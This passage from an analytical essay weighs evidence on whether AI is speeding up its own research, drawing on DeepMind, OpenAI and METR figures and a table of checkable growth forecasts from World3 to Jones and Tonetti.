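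Evidence from inside the AI companies bears more directly on the feedback loops. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If each of those changes takes as much human time as before and the other 12% take none, progress limited by human attention would be only about 14% faster. The true gain may be larger, because people probably spend less time on each change. One would expect roughly this result from Jones and Tonetti's weak links.

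Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported in late November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts can be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, the fall should have slowed. The models above predict something like this acceleration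 when AI takes over research. But the faster fall could also come from a single new method that people discovered, and lower loss on OpenAI's own code does not imply any particular rate of economic growth.

### Which observations would separate the models

Some of the forecasts predict growth rates or turning points that differ enough to detect. The table lists when each can be checked. The dates for Roodman's curve and Herrington's forecast are calculated from their own figures.

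| Forecast | What should happen if it is right | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default scenario | World output grows by 23% in a year | End of 2027 |
| Warm's recalibration of World3 | World vehicle production turns down and stays down | 2028 |
| Nebel and colleagues | Industrial output is collapsing | 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast calibration | American income per person grows by over 6% a year | 2030 |
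| Roodman's central curve | World output grows by 10% a year or more | 2037 |
| Herrington | Growth in industry and food has stopped | About 2041 |

GDP data cannot test the milder forecasts within a reasonable time. Suppose American growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. A lasting rise of four points in annual growth would stand out within a year. A rise of 0.7 points, as Aghion and Bunel estimated, would take about 18 years to distinguish from chance, and a rise of 0.1 points, slightly more than Acemoglu expects, would take about 900. In Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration, growth has risen by only half a point by 2075, which would also be hard to detect.

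The forecasts diverge sooner in the quantities inside the models. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 19% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. That share would be about 17% in 2030 if it kept shrinking at its historical 1.7% a year, and about 5% if it shrank by 17% a year, the pace that explosive growth would need with σ at 0.3. The gap is large enough to detect even with considerable measurement error, though ChatGPT's estimates would need checking against a survey of firms.

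The corresponding quantity for World3 is the share of industrial capital used to obtain fuels and minerals. Turner calculated in 2008 that, on the lower estimate of resources, this share would start to rise noticeably around 2030. In World3 it then rises from 10% to 50% while the remaining resources fall from half the original stock to 30%. A change of that size would appear in national statistics on mining and energy investment well before industrial output fell.

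Repeated measurements of pretraining loss could provide evidence about the software loop as early as 2027. If one new method caused the 2026 jump, the loss should keep falling at the new rate, or its fall should slow again. A self-reinforcing loop with β below 1 would make the loss fall even faster, even if OpenAI's computing power and research staff grew no faster than before. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if OpenAI published figures for its computing power and research staff alongside the loss.
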